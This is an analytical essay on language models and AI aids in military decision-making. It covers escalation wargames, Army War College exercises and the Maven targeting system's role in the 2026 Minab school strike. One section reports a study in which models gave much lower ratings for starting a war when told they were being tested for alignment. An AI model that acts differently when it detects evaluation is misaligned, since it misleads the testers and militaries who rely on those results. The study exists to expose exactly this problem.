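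Some researchers see this sensitivity as a means of control. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before choosing its actions cut the score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. The request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are "premature".

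These studies have shown that the early results were not a fixed property of the technology. But if one short instruction can halve a model's escalation, a careless or hostile one might increase it. The studies tested a single model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Less escalation is not always better advice, since an enemy may exploit restraint, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in Payne's games without a deadline.

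The newest study found the same sensitivity in much stronger models. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were months old at the end of 2026. Each question described five features of the war as either high or low, and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. The models then repeated the ratings with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

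That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. It also changed which facts affected the ratings. The table shows how far a rating moved when a feature changed from low to high, measured in standard deviations so that the two conditions are comparable.

| Feature of the war | Direction of effect | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
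| Probability of success | Raises willingness | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | Raises willingness | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | Lowers willingness | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | Lowers willingness | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | Lowers willingness | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 of the 20 models, up from three, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight given to civilian victims rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance.

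No staff officer would add such a sentence to a request for a plan, and the questions had none of the detail of a real crisis. Chupilkin also had no human participants, who might also answer differently if told that someone was testing their values. The result matters most to people who test models before a military buys them. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its answers may poorly predict the advice it will give in a headquarters. Testers of expert systems had trouble covering every case, but they tested the same rules that users received.

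### Advice at the Army War College

All these experiments gave the models decisions to make. Evidence about models advising real staffs is scarcer and less systematic. Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, in which officers used Scale AI's planning assistant Donovan, running on GPT-4o.

In a Pacific wargame, one team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players realised this about thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

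In the other exercise, Army strategists drafted a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf present this as proof that the model could not go beyond the information it had received.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge about Taiwan, but an ordinary request did not bring it out. Its training data must have contained a great deal on the subject, but nothing in the scenario or the students' papers pointed towards it. GPT-4o might well have raised Taiwan if someone had asked which regional issues the draft had missed, whereas a rule base without a rule on Taiwan could not have done so however the students put their questions.

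For the students, the result was the same as if the knowledge had been missing. The answer read fluently without Taiwan, so they got no sign that anything was absent. But they had overlooked Taiwan themselves, so the exercise doesn't show that the model made their work worse. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. No second team worked on the same problem without Donovan, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time.

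They recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting a model, and that training include cases in which the model breaks down. Thinking first would have given the Pacific team its own plan to compare with Donovan's. It would not have helped the strategists, who did not think of Taiwan either.

### How narrowly to limit the models

Probasco and colleagues accept that large models can support military decisions, but want commanders to confine them to a defined set of tested tasks. They worry most about the all-purpose "battle buddy" that some companies advertise, which identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to drones, all through one chat window. Because the program responds to everything in the same friendly way, users have no reason to notice when they move from a tested task to an untested one.

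Probasco and colleagues propose that a commander authorise a system for a particular time, place and purpose, and withdraw permission when conditions change. Operators would have to qualify on the system, and units would have to show regularly that they could use it properly. Each unit would have an AI safety officer, whose duties would include recording failures and reporting them to developers and other users. Probasco and colleagues also want forecasts to be worded more carefully. A forecast of "a 90% chance of an uprising" invites more trust than a statement that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same signs. The second wording prompts a commander to ask whether the present case resembles those earlier ones.

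One objection to such limits is that they give up the main advantage of large models. Nobody can test in advance for every surrender offer or drifting ship. A model limited to approved tasks would have to refuse when an officer faced something new, which is when broad knowledge is most useful. It would be easier to trust, but it would have much the same gaps as RAND's airfield program.

This objection is convincing against limits on subject matter, but less so against limits on what a staff may do with an answer. In the surrender case, the headquarters could let the model discuss the offer freely and suggest what the staff might have overlooked, while requiring that the route come from the engineers' current map and that no output go directly to the guns. The staff would keep the model's breadth, and a person with better information would check the parts that could kill someone. Two of the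 uses that Probasco and colleagues list, looking for weaknesses in plans and challenging analysts' findings, fit this arrangement well because a wrong objection wastes some time, which is less dangerous than a wrong plan that may go ahead.

Such limits would still work only if people kept to them under pressure. Elbaum and Panter consider the spread of language models through national security agencies inevitable, and prefer to teach users simple ways to control the models. Those methods take little effort and are worth using, but a well-worded prompt cannot correct outdated information, such as an old map. Organisations may also drop their checks when they want faster results. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that Israel's military used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, and afterwards stopped reviewing targets one by one.

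## 2020–2026: Maven from headquarters trials to the Iran war

The US military also wanted faster results when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool for choosing targets was the Maven Smart System, a decision aid that soldiers had tested and reshaped for about five years. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most accounts of the cause depend on what officials told reporters anonymously.

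### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. The system that grew out of it, built mainly by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that commanders would otherwise have to consult eight or nine separate systems.

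*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an earlier version of Maven. Algorithms highlighted possible targets in images, and intelligence analysts reviewed them. The software then sent each strike request up the chain of command for an officer to approve or refuse, and passed approved requests to a firing unit. Analysts later recorded the damage in the same system. By 2026, according to Stanley, Maven also picked out the unit best placed to strike and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions. It is a recommending aid because a person must approve a strike before anything fires, although approval may take only a click on the same screen.

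Maven's developers added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. Accounts of what Claude did there differ. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but helped intelligence officers identify points of interest. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and get a new list within minutes of a strike.

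These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model that only summarises and ranks what is already in the files creates no targets but still influences which ones an officer sees first.

The Pentagon later barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to OpenAI and other companies. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* that the government also acknowledged in a court case that it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, for strikes on Iran.

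### Twenty people and two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the Department of War, the series started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters. Later exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps' commander, General Michael Kurilla, had told his staff he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps".

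The best-known result is Probasco's report that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in US military history. Kahn and colleagues add that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100.

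Nobody gave the two cells the same targets and compared their work. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The team does not say how anyone measured the cells' performance. Kurilla judged the project by how efficient targeting was, so the measure was probably speed or the number of targets handled.

The two staff numbers may also measure different things. The 20 people worked in the cell, while Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff. The corps' cell also had support staff, including engineers from at least 21 companies and staff at the intelligence agencies that collected the images and kept the target files. Counting them would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

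The corps was working in exercises, while the 2003 cell faced an enemy who was hiding and shooting back. The comparison also doesn't count wrong targets. A smaller staff can process as many targets as a large one and still miss more mistakes, because fewer people look at each one.

Army leaders wanted to go further and reach 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds for each decision, if only one person worked on each and nobody had other work to do. A commander who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

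### Engineers beside the soldiers

Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, close to the pace of FRESH's developers at Pearl Harbor. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. Some engineers went with the corps on deployments abroad. The contracts set goals instead of fixed requirements, and the programme sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did better.

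Many soldiers doubted at first that AI would help the artillery. Experience changed their minds, but they did not trust it blindly. When one algorithm became less accurate in changing weather, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy fell. Patriot crews in 2003 had far less freedom to adjust their system.

The soldiers could catch these errors because they could look at the image themselves. An analyst can see that a vehicle the algorithm marked as a tank is a lorry, but cannot tell from an image of a roof whether a file is right to list the building as a barracks.

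Kurilla later led US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and introduced parts of Maven there. Admiral Brad Cooper led the command when the war with Iran began.

### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

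The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, *suggested* roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If both numbers are right and refer to the same targets, officers rejected almost none of them. More likely, reporters have merged two different counts, since many of the first day's targets had probably been on American lists for years. The share of suggestions that officers rejected would be better evidence of how carefully they reviewed them, but neither account gives it.

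### What is known about the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base. Air Force Times reports that Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

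There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, concludes that at least one did. *The New York Times* used satellite images and verified videos to show that a precision strike hit the school at about the time of the attack on the base. American officials told several news organisations that the military's preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion.

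The death toll is less certain. O'Connor puts it at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Associated Press could not find a complete list of the dead.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted the findings of an investigation in April, and the command kept them. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

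A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

### What unnamed officials say went wrong

The most detailed explanation comes from a *Los Angeles Times* report that The Decoder summarises. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The database's automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. According to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report on KSL, Central Command then used the outdated information to set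 the coordinates for the strike.

The Decoder adds that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the wall was already standing. If these reports are right, even the old imagery showed the wall, and newer imagery alone might not have prevented the strike on the school. A reviewer would have needed a still older image to see that the wall was new, or the analyst's note to understand why it mattered.

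More seriously, sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* allege that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. The commanders reportedly did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

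American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional step that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether Central Command took this step. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

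AI's role in the error is the most disputed point. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target lists over decades. But EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and O'Connor cites press reports that include over-reliance on AI among the causes. Klare writes that AI's role is unclear, but also that, according to a preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not supervised adequately.

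*Outlook India* reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true even if Maven recommended the site. If the database listed the school as part of a naval base, Maven could have passed on the error while working as designed. But a program that recommends a building without accounting for the age of the building's file has a design weakness. Outsiders do not know whether Maven displayed the warnings to the officers who approved the strike.

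Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), he argues that the military's use of Claude did not break the company's rules, because a human makes the final decision. He describes the procedure, but not what that person knew about the building.

### When the screen itself is wrong

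The computer's data aboard *Vincennes* were right, so the crew could have corrected their mistake by looking at the console. At Minab, if the reports are accurate, the file itself listed the school as a military building, so checking it carefully would have made an officer more confident in the error.

RAND's airfield program counted a strike as successful if no damage report arrived. Similarly, anyone who relies on a target database entry that nobody has updated assumes the building is still what it was when someone last described it. This assumption is easy to forget because it is usually right.

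In both disasters, someone had the correct information. In 1988 it was on a panel in front of an officer who did not look at it. In 2026 the analyst's note was in a separate tool, where the officers approving the strike probably could not see it. Connecting the databases would help with that problem but not with the bypassed warnings, which the commanders reportedly already had. A stronger safeguard would keep an old entry off the strike list until someone had rechecked it. Commanders would then have to decide openly to strike without that check.

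Minab also shows the limits of close work between users and developers. Soldiers and engineers had improved the parts of Maven that soldiers could see were working badly. Their work did not cover the old target database, which was under the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2020, congressional auditors had criticised the database's long-standing deficiencies.

### What an approving officer can catch

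A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to approve each one, because several can work at once and the military can prepare fixed targets long before it attacks them. Albergotti's sources said that the compound in Minab would have been on a list compiled over decades and examined by military lawyers, and that reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If the reviewers had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a detailed software comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is not known whether anyone did.

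If ten officers review 1,000 targets, each working 12 hours a day for two days, they have about 14 minutes per target. That is enough time to compare two images or search the internet for the place's name, which might well have turned up the school's website, but not to reconstruct the building's history from several agencies' files. Officers have even less time once the war is under way and Maven is producing new lists within minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available for review is "exceedingly small".

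More targets mean more mistaken strikes, even if the quality of review stays the same. If one entry in 100 is dangerously out of date and reviewers catch nine in ten of these, one mistaken strike will remain among 1,000 targets and 13 among 13,000. Review may also become less careful, since experiments suggest that people check an aid less when it is nearly always right. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality".

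Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is less whether a person or a machine decides on a strike than whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can repeat the same error faster.

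Central Command's response to Minab does poorly on this test. Within a week, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's sources say the command had still not ordered the third and most thorough stage by early July, and that it let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from examining failures going back years. That may justify choosing the independent investigation, but it does not explain why officers still selecting targets could not use the interim lessons.

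### The case for speed

Admiral Cooper said in March that AI tools sift large amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the Air Force, cites a more specific benefit from the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is a strong use for speed, because a late warning may be useless, and acting on a false one may only mean taking a detour.

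Faster processing could also protect civilians. An aid that reads new images and reports as they arrive can show that a building has changed use or that people have gathered nearby. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike, because it can examine far more information than human analysts and the school was easy to find online. Some targeting specialists want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person.

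That proposal is technically simple, and the military could have run such a check on its whole target list before the war. The check would raise false alarms, because real military sites also stand near shops and schools, and an officer would have to spend time on each one. Commanders would also have to accept a shorter list on the first day. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

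To show that speed spared civilians in Iran, researchers would have to compare civilian deaths per strike with those in earlier campaigns, adjusting for the types of target. They would need reliable death counts, but four months after the Minab school strike there was no full list even of the people killed there.

Speed might also save lives by ending a war sooner. Cooper said American forces had met their military objectives in under 40 days. But according to O'Connor, Cooper told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.
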